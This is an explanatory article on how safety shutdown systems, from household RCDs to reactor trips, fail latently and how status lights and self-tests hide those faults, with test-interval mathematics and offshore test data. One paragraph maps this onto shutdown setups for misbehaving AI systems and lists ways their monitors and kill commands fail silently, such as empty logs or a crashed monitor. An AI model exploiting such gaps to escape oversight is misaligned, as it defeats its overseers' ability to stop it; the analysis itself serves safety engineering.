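# Functional Testing of Safety Shutdown Systems and the Failures That Status Indicators Hide

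## How safety shutdown systems work and how their failures stay hidden

A safety shutdown system brings a machine, a plant or an electrical circuit to a safe state when something goes wrong. Chemical works, nuclear reactors and offshore platforms have them, and so do many homes. The household version is the residual-current device (RCD), which Americans call a ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI). This switch cuts the power when current leaks out of a circuit, possibly through a person. Years may pass before anyone needs it, and it can break during that time without the household noticing, because the lights and sockets still work.

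### The household device

An RCD compares the current flowing to an appliance through one conductor with the current returning through another. Both conductors pass through a small transformer, and in a healthy circuit the two currents are equal and opposite, so they cancel out. When some of the current returns by another path, such as through a damaged appliance or a hand on a live wire, they no longer cancel. The difference produces a signal in the transformer that releases a latch and opens the switch. Danish rules allow household devices a rating of at most 30 milliamperes (mA) of leakage. American devices react to as little as 6 mA, according to *What Is a GFCI?*, a fact sheet from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

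Some models have a small lamp that lights while power is present. A lit lamp is good evidence that the device has power, but it doesn't show whether the latch works. Pressing the test button sends a small current around the transformer instead of through it. This creates a real imbalance, and the switch opens if the transformer, the trip unit and the latch all work. *Work using electrically powered equipment*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes the button as a check that the device's "mechanism is free and functioning".

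Latches sometimes seize. Dust can make the tripping part stick, and some manufacturers once used a latch oil that hardened with age. The Danish Safety Technology Authority's *Field test of installed residual current devices in Denmark* (2009) reports results for 966 devices, nearly all of them in homes. Staff of two electricity companies tested the devices during visits to service or replace meters. They drew a 30 mA fault current through each device, and a response slower than 300 milliseconds counted as a failure. The Authority counted 69 devices (7.1%) that did not work properly. The rate was 10.9% for the older of two types, which Danish rules allowed in new installations only until 1994, and 2.0% for the newer type. The Authority attributes most of the gap to ageing because the two types have the same mechanics. That is plausible, but the survey has no record of each device's age, so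 it cannot fully separate the effect of age from that of type.

The testers then pressed each test button. Excluding six devices that were slow at first and recovered after a trip or two, 58 faulty devices had a recorded button result. The button exposed the fault in 25 of them. The other 33 opened when the button was pressed, even though they had just failed to respond properly to a leakage of the size they are meant to catch. One probable reason is that the button creates an imbalance of 70–75 mA, and a stiff latch that holds at 30 mA may release at 75 mA. The testers had been told never to operate a device before measuring it. Otherwise, a single press would probably have freed the latches of the six recovering devices and kept their faults out of the record.

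The Electrical Safety Council's *RCDs put to the test* (2007) reported better results in Britain, where more than 96% of 607 devices in social housing worked fully. The Council believed that the button would have exposed most, if not all, of the rest. The faults included welded contacts, misaligned parts, foreign matter inside the device, and six cases where someone had deliberately shorted out the RCD to stop unwanted trips. The Council's belief is more plausible for faults like these than for a sluggish latch, and the Danish figure deserves more weight because the testers there pressed the buttons and counted the results. The great majority of the British householders admitted they had never pressed theirs.

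Pressing the test button also proves little unless someone checks whether the power goes off. The contacts can weld together, so the mechanism clicks but current keeps flowing. Clark (1992), in *Magna Electrical Construction Co, Inc. Letter Requesting Ground Fault Circuit Interrupter Information*, circulated a technical note on this problem from OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency. The test current in an American device may not exceed 9 mA, which is close to the trip level, so the button is a fair check of sensitivity. It may not show whether the contacts open, and the note's remedy is to plug in a load and see whether it goes dead. Few people seem to know this. Smith (2009), in *Consumer Opinion Forum, Survey #2*, asked volunteers on CPSC's website to imagine that they had unplugged everything and pressed the test button, and that the reset button had popped forward. Of those who answered,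 77% thought the device would protect them, and only 13% correctly said there was not enough information to tell. The sample was not random, but Smith expected these volunteers to be more aware of safety than the general public.

### From the sensor to the valve

Industrial systems have the same parts, but they are larger and further apart. When a pipeline fills a tank with petrol, for example, operators watch a level gauge and close the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full. If they don't close it in time, a separate high-level trip takes over. A sensor near the top of the tank detects the liquid, and a logic unit, which may be a single relay or a safety computer, applies a fixed rule to the sensor's signal. A shut-off valve on the inlet line then closes. The process industry calls such equipment "safety instrumented systems", and HSE's *Functional safety* describes them as sensors, logic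 and final elements. The final element is the part that does the stopping, which here is the shut-off valve.

A channel is one complete path from sensor through logic to final element. A trip is the automatic action that makes the plant safe, and a demand is an occasion when the plant actually needs that action. In the RCD, the transformer is the sensor, the trip unit is the logic, and the latch and contacts are the final element. All the parts of a channel have to work on the same occasion, because a working sensor and logic unit can't make the plant safe if the valve has rusted open.

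### Safe, dangerous and latent failures

A part can fail safely or dangerously. If the tank's sensor wrongly signals "full", the valve closes and stops the delivery unnecessarily, which engineers call a safe failure. If the sensor keeps signalling "not full" while the liquid rises past it, the failure is dangerous because the trip will not happen. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* likewise distinguishes safe failures, which can cause spurious trips, from dangerous ones, which can prevent the system from operating when the plant needs it. Both kinds occur in any large population of equipment. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, give an illustrative case of 750 devices over ten years, in which 38 of the 52 failures are safe and 14 are dangerous.

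Failures also differ in how easily they are noticed. A safe failure is usually noticed because it stops the delivery. Some dangerous failures are also found quickly. For example, a sensor signal that drops to an impossible value can set off a fault alarm. The other dangerous failures are latent, meaning that the safety action is already impossible but nothing shows it until a demand or a test. HSE's guidance on proof testing calls such failures "undetected", and the chance that one is present grows with every month without a test.

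### Designs that trip on loss of power

Designers can turn dangerous failures into safe ones by building the channel so that it needs power to keep the plant running but none to stop it. On the tank, an electric coil holds the shut-off valve open against a spring. The logic unit trips the valve by cutting the current, which lets the spring close it. A broken wire or a blown fuse also cuts the current, so either fault closes the valve and somebody investigates.

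A typical GFCI, by contrast, needs current through a trip coil to open its contacts, so a break in that coil can leave the outlet live and unprotected. *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2020), from the testing company Intertek, reproduces changed clauses of UL 943, the American GFCI standard. It lists a broken trip coil among the single faults that can leave a device unable to respond.

A shutdown system that trips on loss of power can still have many hidden faults. Cutting the current only releases the valve; the spring has to move it. If the stem has corroded into place or the spring has snapped, the valve stays open. Before a demand, the wiring is intact, the supply is healthy, and the valve is open, as it should be during a delivery. A seized latch in an RCD is the same kind of fault on a smaller scale. A float that jams in the low position sends a valid "not full" signal, and a relay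 with welded contacts can keep feeding the coil after the logic has signalled a trip. In each case the faulty state looks identical to the normal one. The fail-safe action can itself be broken, which is presumably why Green and Bell want a test procedure to include removing the signal and the supplies to see what the equipment does.

### Redundancy and voting

Extra channels help against failures that affect one channel at a time. The voting rule sets how many channels must signal a trip before the plant trips. With one-out-of-two voting, either of two channels can trip the plant alone, so one failed channel doesn't prevent a trip, but either channel can also stop the plant by mistake. With two-out-of-two voting, both channels must signal, so one channel can't stop the plant by mistake, but one failed channel can prevent a needed trip. Two-out-of-three voting tolerates one failure of either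 kind but requires a third channel.

The table shows this for hypothetical channels that each have a 1% chance of having failed dangerously and a 1% chance of tripping falsely, assuming they fail independently of one another.

| Voting | Chance that a needed trip does not happen | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1% | 1% |
| One-out-of-two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two-out-of-two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
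| Two-out-of-three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The two-out-of-three figure is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ with *p* = 0.01. The first term is the probability that exactly two channels fail, which can happen in three ways, and the second is the probability that all three fail.

Assuming that channels fail independently is optimistic, because a single cause, such as a bad batch of valves, can disable several channels together (a common-cause failure). Redundancy can also hide failures. If the tank has two complete channels, each with its own valve, and one channel has failed, a test that triggers both sensors at once still stops the flow. The system passes the test even though it has no redundancy left. HSE's guidance mentions redundant channels among the places where test methods miss faults, and Green and Bell ask for a test of every voting configuration.

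### Self-diagnosis and functional tests

Many modern systems run continuous self-diagnosis, in which the equipment checks its supply voltages, signal ranges and the agreement between sensors while it stays in service. A functional test, or proof test, makes the system perform all or part of its safety action, and has to find the failures that self-diagnosis misses. The process-industry standard IEC 61511, which Green and Bell quote, defines a proof test as a "[p]eriodic test performed to detect dangerous hidden failures".

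In *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2008), CPSC staff objected that a failed GFCI could go on supplying power and gave no warning unless the user tested it by hand. They had been urging manufacturers since 2005 to develop a self-testing model. One manufacturer, Hubbell, had already begun work on the idea in 2002. According to the trade magazine EC&M, early versions physically opened and closed their contacts, which is a full functional test, but customers disliked this because even a momentary loss of power could disrupt sensitive electronics.

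Automatic self-monitoring became compulsory for GFCIs made from 29 June 2015, according to Electrical Contractor's *NEMA and UL Revise GFCI Standard, Phase Out Old GFCIs*. For permanently connected devices, Intertek's 2020 notice requires the automatic test to run "without opening the circuit interrupter contacts". Laboratories verify the feature by introducing faults into sample devices, but under the same notice welded power contacts "need not be considered". The automatic test therefore checks the sensing circuit and much of the electronics far more often than any householder would, but it does not check that the contacts open to cut the power. This is reasonable as long as somebody still presses the test button with a lamp plugged in to confirm that the power goes off.

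For certain faults, including a broken trip coil, the standard accepts an alternative that depends on the hand test. After the test, a failed device must either supply no power or give a visible or audible sign of failure. According to a letter from CPSC staff (Lee, 2021), UL, which publishes the standard, accepted a circuit-breaker handle that did not move as a visible sign of failure until July 2020, when the standard's technical panel voted that the handle must visibly move. Under the August 2025 revision, summarised in Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2026), a breaker that signals failure only through its handle must not leave the handle at "ON" when the test sequence ends.

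### Control systems and protective systems

Ordinary control equipment needs much less of this testing for faults, because daily use also tests it. HSE's page on functional safety describes a basic process control system as the equipment for everyday control, which designers normally build to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents. The tank's gauge and the operators' inlet valve are part of this system, and operators use them at every delivery. If the gauge sticks, its readings soon stop making sense, and if the valve sticks, the next delivery goes wrong and someone calls a fitter.

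Normal operation does not exercise the high-level sensor or the shut-off valve. When operators control the level well, the liquid never reaches the sensor, so no one learns whether the trip works. The trip also cannot share the gauge that operators use every day. HSE points out that accidents often begin with a failure of the control system, and if a shared gauge stuck, it would cause the overfill and disable the protection against it. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Consider robust tank overfill prevention* accordingly explains that the gauge and the high-level alarm must not share a sensor. This separation is right, but it means that daily use does not reveal faults in the protective sensor.

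Shutdown arrangements for misbehaving AI systems have the same parts, built in software. The sensor is a monitor that reads the system's reasoning or actions and flags suspected misbehaviour. This monitor is a program, often another AI model. The logic is the escalation rule, which determines what happens after a flag, such as whether an engineer gets a call or the job stops at once. The final element is the means of ending the job, such as a command that kills the running processes. A demand occurs when the AI system is doing something that somebody needs to stop. Each part can fail latently. A monitor that receives empty logs raises no flags, so its output looks the same as when nothing is wrong, like the signal from the jammed float. An alert can go to an address that nobody reads, and a stop command can lack the permissions it needs. Software also has no automatic equivalent of tripping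 on loss of power, so if the monitor crashes, the job continues unless somebody has built it to halt.

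## What a status indicator can and cannot show

People who depend on a shutdown system seldom see it act, so they judge its condition from lamps, displays, log entries and self-test results. These status indicators get their signals from different places, and the panel label often doesn't make the source clear. The panel for the petrol tank's high-level trip, for example, could have any of the five indicators in the table.

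| What the indicator reports | Example on the tank | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Power present | A lamp shows that the logic unit has electricity | The valve stem has corroded into place |
| Command sent | A lamp shows that the logic unit has cut the current to the coil | The spring has snapped, so the valve stays open |
| Position of the device | A switch on the valve stem shows "closed" | The stem has broken away from the plate that blocks the flow |
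| Effect on the process | A flow meter on the inlet line reads zero | The supplier's pump has stopped, and the valve is still open |
| Self-test passed | The logic unit finds no fault in its own circuits | The float in the sensor has jammed in the low position |

The lamp on a household RCD reports only power. The other four kinds of indicator have each misled people in practice.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

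In March 1979, about half the core of the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after operators took an indicator lamp as proof that a relief valve had closed. The reactor kept its cooling water under high pressure to keep it from boiling, and the valve opened if the pressure rose too high. The valve had stuck open in an incident a year earlier. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the lamp was added to the control room after that incident, but it showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve. An electric current opened the valve, and the lamp showed when that current had gone off. The valve then had to close mechanically, and the lamp's circuit did not detect whether it did.

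The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), published eight days after the accident, gives a preliminary chronology. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March the reactor lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the cooling water. Backup pumps started, but someone had left valves in their lines shut. Pressure in the reactor rose, and within six seconds the relief valve opened. The reactor tripped a few seconds later, as it should have. By 15 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stayed open. The operators saw from the lamp that the current was off and assumed the valve had shut. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for well over two hours.

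Several other readings did not fit a closed valve. The pressure kept falling, and at two minutes it was low enough to start the emergency injection pumps automatically. At six minutes it reached 1,350 pounds per square inch, and water at 584 °F began to flash into steam. The relief valve discharged into a drain tank, and at 15 minutes the tank's safety disc burst because the discharge had not stopped. Liptak (2009) adds in *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?* that there was a high-temperature alarm at the outlet of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. He writes that the operators did not trust their alarms.

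The operators trusted the water level in the pressurizer, which began to rise after about a minute and soon went off the top of its scale. The reactor was losing water, but steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose as the total fell. The operators inferred that the reactor had too much water and switched off one injection pump at about four and a half minutes and another at ten and a half. The President's Commission found that they had never had specific training on the dangers of cooling water reaching its boiling point, and did not recognise the condition when it arose. They isolated the relief valve about 2.3 hours into the accident, after the core had begun to heat up.

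The NRC's early response dealt with how operators read their instruments. Its bulletin of 5 April required operators of reactors from the same manufacturer to have instructions not to rely on pressurizer level alone, but also to check pressure and other readings. None of its twelve actions was to add a new lamp for the relief valve. Later commentators have concentrated on the lamp. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes and writes that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy". Liptak proposes a switch on the valve itself, an alarm if the valve's position conflicts with the command, and a flow detector at the inlet of the drain tank. The alarm is the best part of this proposal because it would not depend on a busy operator noticing a conflict between two lamps.

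### When the position switch is wrong

A position switch is itself a mechanism, and it can fail while the valve's condition changes. In *Events Involving Undetected Unavailability of the Turbine Driven AFW Train*, Trager (1984) examined five events at American reactors in 1982 and 1983. Each involved a steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pump, a backup that supplies the steam generators when the normal supply fails. Steam reaches the pump's turbine through a valve that can snap shut to protect the turbine. Plant staff then call the valve "tripped", and the pump cannot run until someone latches the valve again.

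On 3 August 1983, after maintenance and testing at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey, an operator apparently pressed the "trip" button instead of the "stop" button for a pump that supplies water to the steam generators. A control room lamp should have shown that the pump was tripped, but it stayed dark because the limit switch that signals the lamp was out of adjustment. The trip valve is supposed to push this switch at the end of its travel. On 11 August, the pump failed to start when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. It had been out of service for eight days, although the plant's operating rules allowed only three.

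Salem 1 had a lamp for "tripped" but none for "latched", so a dark lamp could mean either a ready valve or a broken lamp circuit. The plant requested a design change to add a "latched" indication and had someone look at the valve every day in the meantime. A positive indication can reveal a dead circuit, but it was not enough at Ginna, a reactor in New York State, where the red "latched" lamp stayed on after the valve tripped in December 1983. The plant believed that a contractor working nearby had bumped the lever. Insulation debris in the linkage then kept the valve from travelling far enough to move the limit switch. That one switch controlled both the red and green lamps on the panel, so the green lamp was no check on the red one. An operator found the fault on a routine walk through the plant because the valve's position was easy to see from beside it.

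The position lamp worked at Salem 2, the neighbouring reactor, when an operator left the same kind of valve tripped after a test in October 1983. Control room staff noticed the lit trip lamp about an hour later. Trager judged that the five events had minor safety significance because electrically driven backup pumps were available each time. The events are still good evidence about indicators, because the Salem 1 and Ginna panels were wrong for ordinary reasons.

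### Browns Ferry: the valves opened and the rods stopped

At Browns Ferry 3, a reactor in Alabama, the safety action failed even though the position indication was correct. On 28 June 1980, operators were shutting the reactor down for work on its feedwater system. At roughly a third of full power, they started a manual scram, which should drive all the control rods into the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980) reports that 76 of the 185 rods, all on the east side, did not insert fully. Operators needed four scrams over 14 minutes to get every rod in.

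In *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, Lanik (1981) draws on the work of AEOD, an NRC office that analyses operating events, to explain why control rods on the east side did not fully enter the core. High-pressure water under a piston pushes each rod in, and the water above the piston drains through a valve into the scram discharge volume, a set of wide pipes that should be nearly empty. The east and west sides have separate sets. The operators saw the discharge valves on the east side open, and later tests found no blockage in the lines from the rods. Lanik concluded that the east pipes were already largely full, so the water above the pistons could not get out.

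The timing of the repeated scrams supports this. The pipes had 93 seconds to drain between the first and second scrams, which would free about 18 gallons at the normal rate of 11.6 gallons a minute (93/60 × 11.6). Judging from tests by General Electric, the manufacturer, the rod movement in the second scram needed about 20.5 gallons. Before the third scram, 53 seconds of draining would have freed 10.2 gallons, and the movement needed about 9. The same method gives roughly 40 gallons of free space before the first scram, in pipes that should have had about 300. These estimates assume a particular leakage past the pistons, but they agree closely enough to make Lanik's explanation convincing.

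The designers had foreseen that water might collect in the pipes, so they included four float switches to scram the reactor automatically before too much accumulated. But the switches were in a separate tank on the west side. The east pipes drained into this tank through about 150 feet of two-inch pipe that fell only some 19 inches. The tank had its own short drain, so water could run out as fast as it trickled in, and the east pipes could fill while the tank stayed almost empty. The switches gave no warning before the scram because the tank held too little water. Lanik found that they could not have protected the east side even if every drain had been clear. The investigators never determined why the water had collected, though an obstruction in a drain or vent was the most likely cause.

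Checks at other reactors found faults in the switches themselves. NRC's *Issue 41* reports that two of four level switches at Hatch 2 did not work because their floats had collapsed. A collapsed float does not rise, so the switch gives the same signal as it would in a dry tank.

Browns Ferry installed ultrasonic sensors on the discharge pipes to measure the water in them continuously. The NRC's permanent design criteria required the pipes and tank to be connected well enough for the level switches to act before the reactor lost its ability to scram, even with no drainage. The criteria also required control room indicators showing the positions of the vent and drain valves.

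Lanik's office then found another way for the pipes to fill unnoticed. Compressed air held the discharge valves shut, and if its pressure dropped, the valves could open slightly with no indication in the control room. A leak of 2 gallons a minute at each of the 185 rods would send 370 gallons a minute into pipes that hold about 600 gallons in all, without moving the rods much. Lanik calls that rate feasible but thinks lower rates are more probable. Operators might have had only a few minutes to notice and act, so the NRC ordered an automatic scram on low air pressure.

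### The ready light on a defibrillator

An automated external defibrillator (AED) may hang on an office wall for years before anyone needs it. It analyses the heart rhythm of a person who has collapsed and delivers an electric shock if the rhythm is one a shock can treat. Many models test themselves on a schedule and show a green light if the test finds no fault, so the light can stay green when the device has a fault that the test doesn't check for.

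In 2009 the American manufacturer Cardiac Science acknowledged that self-tests might miss failed components in about 300,000 AEDs worldwide, all made since August 2003. Medical Device Daily, a trade publication, quotes a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finding that failed resistors "are not always detected during unit self-testing" and can prevent a shock. A device with this fault could therefore keep showing a green indicator. NS Medical Devices reports that the company had received 64 complaints about four resistors, two of them linked to a failure to deliver therapy. The company predicted that about one device in 75,000 would have the problem. That rate implies only four devices out of 300,000, so the prediction presumably covers a narrower kind of failure than the complaints do. Complaints are also a poor measure of how common the fault is, because an undetected fault in an unused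 AED produces none.

A later self-test can also cancel a correct warning from an earlier one. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Lifeline AED Defibtech Sentry* (2007) describes a software error in 22,197 AEDs from another manufacturer, Defibtech. The error could let a self-test clear a low-battery result from an earlier self-test. The owner might then see no warning on a device that could not deliver a shock.

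It is hard to say how often a ready light is wrong. ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016) cites about 72,000 adverse-event reports to the FDA between January 2005 and September 2014. That total covers AED problems generally, including faults that were obvious at once, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate for the light.

### From present state to readiness

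There is a general argument that no indicator of this kind can show a safety system to be ready:

- An indicator reports a present state, such as "current on", "valve open" or "no fault found".
- Readiness is an ability to change state when a demand comes.
- A valve that has stuck open and a healthy valve that happens to be open look the same.
- Therefore no display of present state establishes readiness.

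Position lamps show the two valves as the same, but other measurements could tell them apart, because a corroded stem differs physically from a clean one long before anyone needs the valve. Likewise, the water at Browns Ferry was already present, and a gauge on the right pipe would have revealed it. The ability to act depends on the present condition of the parts, so an observer who could measure everything relevant would know whether the valve could close.

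A status display measures only a few things, so a normal reading rules out only the faults that would have changed it. An abnormal reading can show that a system is not ready, but a normal reading could show that it is ready only if designers had identified every fault that could prevent the safety action and measured each one reliably. The designers at Browns Ferry identified the relevant fault but measured it in the wrong place.

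A test that tries to close the valve does not depend on a list of anticipated faults, because a corroded stem, a snapped spring and a fault that no engineer has thought of would all visibly leave the valve open. A successful test is much better evidence that the valve can close than a normal indicator lamp is, but it does not guarantee that the valve will close the next day. Trager records that the steam-driven pump at San Onofre 3 in California passed a test on 30 October 1983 and failed to start when the plant needed it 25 hours later.

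Diagnostics can still detect some causes of failure without moving anything. In a recall of a different Cardiac Science line, Pharma Intelligence's *AED recalls* reports that the ready indicator had identified 650 devices with faulty capacitors. The 2009 problem also involved a relay whose failure, according to FDA, could delay or prevent a shock. NS Medical Devices counts 114 complaints of "Service Required" messages from that relay, with no reported case of a device being unable to deliver therapy. The self-test was apparently catching that fault before a rescue. Although the light cannot prove that a device is ready, ignoring it would be a serious mistake.

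A display can lower the chance that a hidden fault is present, and it can do so every day, while a manual test might happen once a year. For a fault with a well-understood electrical signature, a good diagnostic may be better than a manual test, but it doesn't help with faults outside its scope. Cardiac Science's self-test detected the relay fault but missed some failed resistors, and the green light didn't show the owner which parts the test had covered. The company proposed a software update that would extend the test to this one known resistor fault, but the FDA pointed out that detection would not prevent the resistors from failing.

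Another valid objection is that a direct measurement would have helped a great deal at Three Mile Island. Fifteen seconds into the accident, the relief valve had already received its demand to close, and the operators needed to know whether it had closed, but the lamp showed only the command. A working position switch, or a flow detector on the discharge line, could have shown that the valve was still open about two hours before anyone isolated it. The accident is poor support for the argument about readiness, because the operators needed to know the valve's present state. During a demand, an indicator of position or effect is far more useful than one of command.

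A position switch or flow detector would have helped only once the valve had stuck open. On the day before the accident, the switch would have read "closed" and the detector would have shown no sudden discharge, whether or not the valve could close again after opening. Operators also still need to understand what a measured effect means. The open valve caused the changes in the drain tank and the falling pressure, and it indirectly caused the rising pressurizer level that led the operators to turn off the pumps.

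## How long a hidden failure lasts: test intervals and the chance of failure on demand

If the spring on the petrol tank's shut-off valve snaps the day after a yearly test, the tank goes almost a year without overfill protection, but if it snaps the day before the next test, the tank is unprotected for only a day. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a channel does not act when needed, averaged over such cases.

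### From a failure rate to a probability

Suppose that dangerous undetected failures occur in one channel at a constant rate of *λ* per year, and that staff test the channel every *T* years. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the channel has failed is 1 − e^(−*λt*). This is close to *λt* when *λt* is small, and Green and Bell accept the approximation below 0.1. The chance of a hidden fault therefore climbs in almost a straight line, from zero just after one test to *λT* just before the next. The test then reveals any fault, somebody repairs it, and the chance returns to zero. On a graph covering several years the line looks like the teeth of a saw, and its average height is half its peak:

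PFD ≈ (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *λt* d*t* = *λT*/2

The same result follows without calculus. The chance that a fault arises between two tests is about *λT*. On average it arises halfway through, so it is present for half the interval.

In an example from Green and Bell, *λ* is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 0.014 per year, which is one dangerous failure in about 71 years. The table applies this rate to the tank, with the illustrative assumption that the operators let the level rise too high once in ten years.

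| Time between tests | PFD | Average time between overfills that the trip fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.007 | 1,400 years |
| 2 years | 0.014 | 710 years |
| 5 years | 0.035 | 290 years |
| 10 years | 0.07 | 140 years |

The equipment is identical in every row, so the whole difference comes from how long a fault can stay hidden.

These figures assume that *λT* is small, but the approximation is still close at ten years, where the exact average is 0.067 instead of 0.07. They also assume prompt repair. If the plant runs without protection for a month after each failed test, that adds roughly *λ*/12, or 0.0012, which is a sixth of the PFD for yearly testing. The figures also assume that the test finds every dangerous fault, because any it misses can last for many years. Demands must be equally likely throughout the interval, since the PFD just before the yearly test is 0.014, twice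 the average. The weakest assumption is the constant failure rate, which does not account for ageing.

### Safety integrity levels

The standard IEC 61511 uses average PFD to sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Level 1 covers PFDs from 0.01 up to 0.1, so a level 1 function responds correctly to at least nine demands in ten. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 covers PFDs from 0.00001 up to 0.0001. A plant's risk analysis determines which level each function needs.

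The channel in the example is at level 2 with yearly tests but drops to level 1 if it is tested every two years. The boundary is at *T* = 2 × 0.01/0.014, or about 17 months, so a plant that postpones its yearly test by six months no longer has level 2 protection over that interval. The sharp boundary can mislead, though, because a PFD of 0.0099 is hardly better than one of 0.0101, and few plants know *λ* precisely enough to distinguish them.

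A low calculated PFD is not enough to meet a safety integrity level. The Green and Bell slides also require enough redundancy and measures against systematic faults such as design errors. Those measures are necessary because the formula *λT*/2 covers only random hardware failures, and design errors do not occur at a constant rate. Even with an accurate *λ*, the true chance of failure is higher than the calculated one if the design contains an error that the test does not reveal. More frequent tests would not have corrected the misplaced float switches at Browns Ferry, for example.

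### What a run of passed tests proves

The calculation needs a value for *λ*, and a single plant's test record is usually too short to provide one. Suppose that the trip has passed *n* tests and failed none. If *p* is its chance of failing any one test, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

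(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 clean tests the bound is 9.5%, or about 10%. A mechanism that failed one time in ten would still pass 30 tests in a row about 4% of the time. The true failure rate may be far lower than one in ten, but 30 passes are not enough to show it. A bound of 1% takes about 300 clean tests, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

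Repeating the test quickly does not solve this problem. Six faulty residual-current devices in the Danish survey worked again after one or two trips, so 30 presses in one afternoon could have produced one failure and 29 passes from a device that was unfit before the first press. For faults that develop during waiting, the useful count is the number of separate waiting periods that ended in a pass.

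With no failures in *H* channel-years, the upper bound on *λ* is about 3/*H*. A single channel with yearly tests needs *λ* below 0.02 to reach level 2. Supporting that figure takes 150 channel-years without a failure, which would take 150 years with one tank or one year with 150 similar tanks.

This is why engineers pool records. Green and Bell divide the number of failures by the total operating time when there are more than ten failures, and recommend a chi-squared method when there are fewer. With no failures, the chi-squared method gives the same 3/*H*. In their illustrative fleet of 750 devices, 14 dangerous failures over ten years give a rate of 0.0019 per device per year. They require the pooled devices to be the same and to work in the same conditions. They would generally revise the rate used in the design only if the observed rate is worse. This is sensible, because short runs of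 good luck are common, and operators who relax their assumptions after one may not discover the mistake for years.

### Failures found by tests offshore

Norway has one of the largest public records of this kind. Havtil's *Risikonivå i norsk petroleumsvirksomhet* (2026), the annual risk report from the country's offshore safety regulator, collects the results of routine tests on safety equipment. In 2025 operators reported 95,354 tests in the ten categories below, and the equipment failed 644 of them (0.7%). For most categories, the industry sets its own norm for the share of tests failed.

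| Equipment | Tests in 2025 | Failures | Share failed | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 33,004 | 42 | 0.13% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 17,386 | 51 | 0.29% | 1% |
| Shutdown valves on risers (pipes up from the seabed) | 1,316 | 10 | 0.76% | 1% |
| Wing and master valves at the top of a well | 18,101 | 130 | 0.72% | 2% |
| Downhole safety valves inside a well | 7,316 | 205 | 2.80% | 2% |
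| Blowdown valves, which release gas pressure | 3,279 | 36 | 1.10% | 1% |
| Pressure safety valves | 5,028 | 111 | 2.21% | 4% |
| Blowout preventers, which seal a well during drilling | 2,915 | 16 | 0.55% | None |
| Deluge valves, which release firewater | 1,940 | 22 | 1.13% | 1% |
| Fire pumps (start test) | 5,069 | 21 | 0.41% | 0.5% |

The detectors did much better than most of the valves. A test at the end of an interval finds any detectable fault that has arisen since the last test, so the share that failed is an estimate of *λT*. The average PFD is about half that share, or about 1.4% for the downhole valves. The share also depends on how often operators test. If 2.8% of valves fail, *λ* is 0.028 per year with yearly tests and twice that with six-monthly tests. Havtil notes that operators use different intervals and that it has not examined the effect.

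The results also depend on the averaging method. The table divides all failures by all tests, so facilities that test the most have the most influence. Havtil also calculates each facility's failure share and averages the shares with equal weight. By that method, the riser valves' share rises to 1.6%, which misses their norm, while the downhole valves' share falls to 1.9%, which just meets theirs. Neither method tells us much about the riser valves on a single platform, because facilities that tested them performed only 19 tests on average. One failure in 19 tests gives a share of 5%. Even with no failures, the upper bound is about 15%, too high to show that the valves meet a norm of 1%.

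Failure shares also differ a good deal between operators. One operator's share for downhole valves was 5.65%, twice the overall figure, though small numbers and different test intervals may explain part of the gap. A plant that uses an industry average for *λ* could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The number of detector tests has fallen by more than 40% since 2013, from 58,407 to 33,004 for fire and from 29,974 to 17,386 for gas. Operators attribute some of the recent fall to changes in test intervals. The share of tests that detectors failed also fell, from 0.20% to 0.13% for fire and from 0.67% to 0.29% for gas, although longer intervals should have raised it if the failure rate was constant. The detectors may have become more reliable, or operators may have lengthened the intervals mainly for detectors with good records. Industry totals cannot separate these explanations, but they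 show no sign so far that longer intervals have done harm.

A planned test interval gives no protection if the test isn't done. Havtil (2026) reports in its English summary that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms, measured in hours, nearly doubled in 2025. Several facilities also appear to have missed their own schedules for safety-critical work.

### Breaker tests at American reactors after 1983

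In February 1983, failures at the Salem 1 reactor forced American engineers to set a test interval from very little data. Two circuit breakers in series supplied the power that held up the control rods, and opening either one should have dropped the rods into the core. On 25 February neither breaker opened on an automatic signal, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later.

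The owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, proposed to test each breaker's main release mechanism every 31 days instead of every 62, and a second release mechanism every 7 days. A week after the failure, Houston (1983), in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, checked these intervals for the NRC against a target PFD of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the pair of breakers. The memo reached this target in two ways.

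The first calculation treats the pair as one system. The Salem failure was the only one of its kind in about 250 reactor-years at American plants with Westinghouse reactors, so *λ* is 1/250, or 0.004 per year. Setting *λT*/2 equal to the target gives *T* = 0.015 years, or about 6 days.

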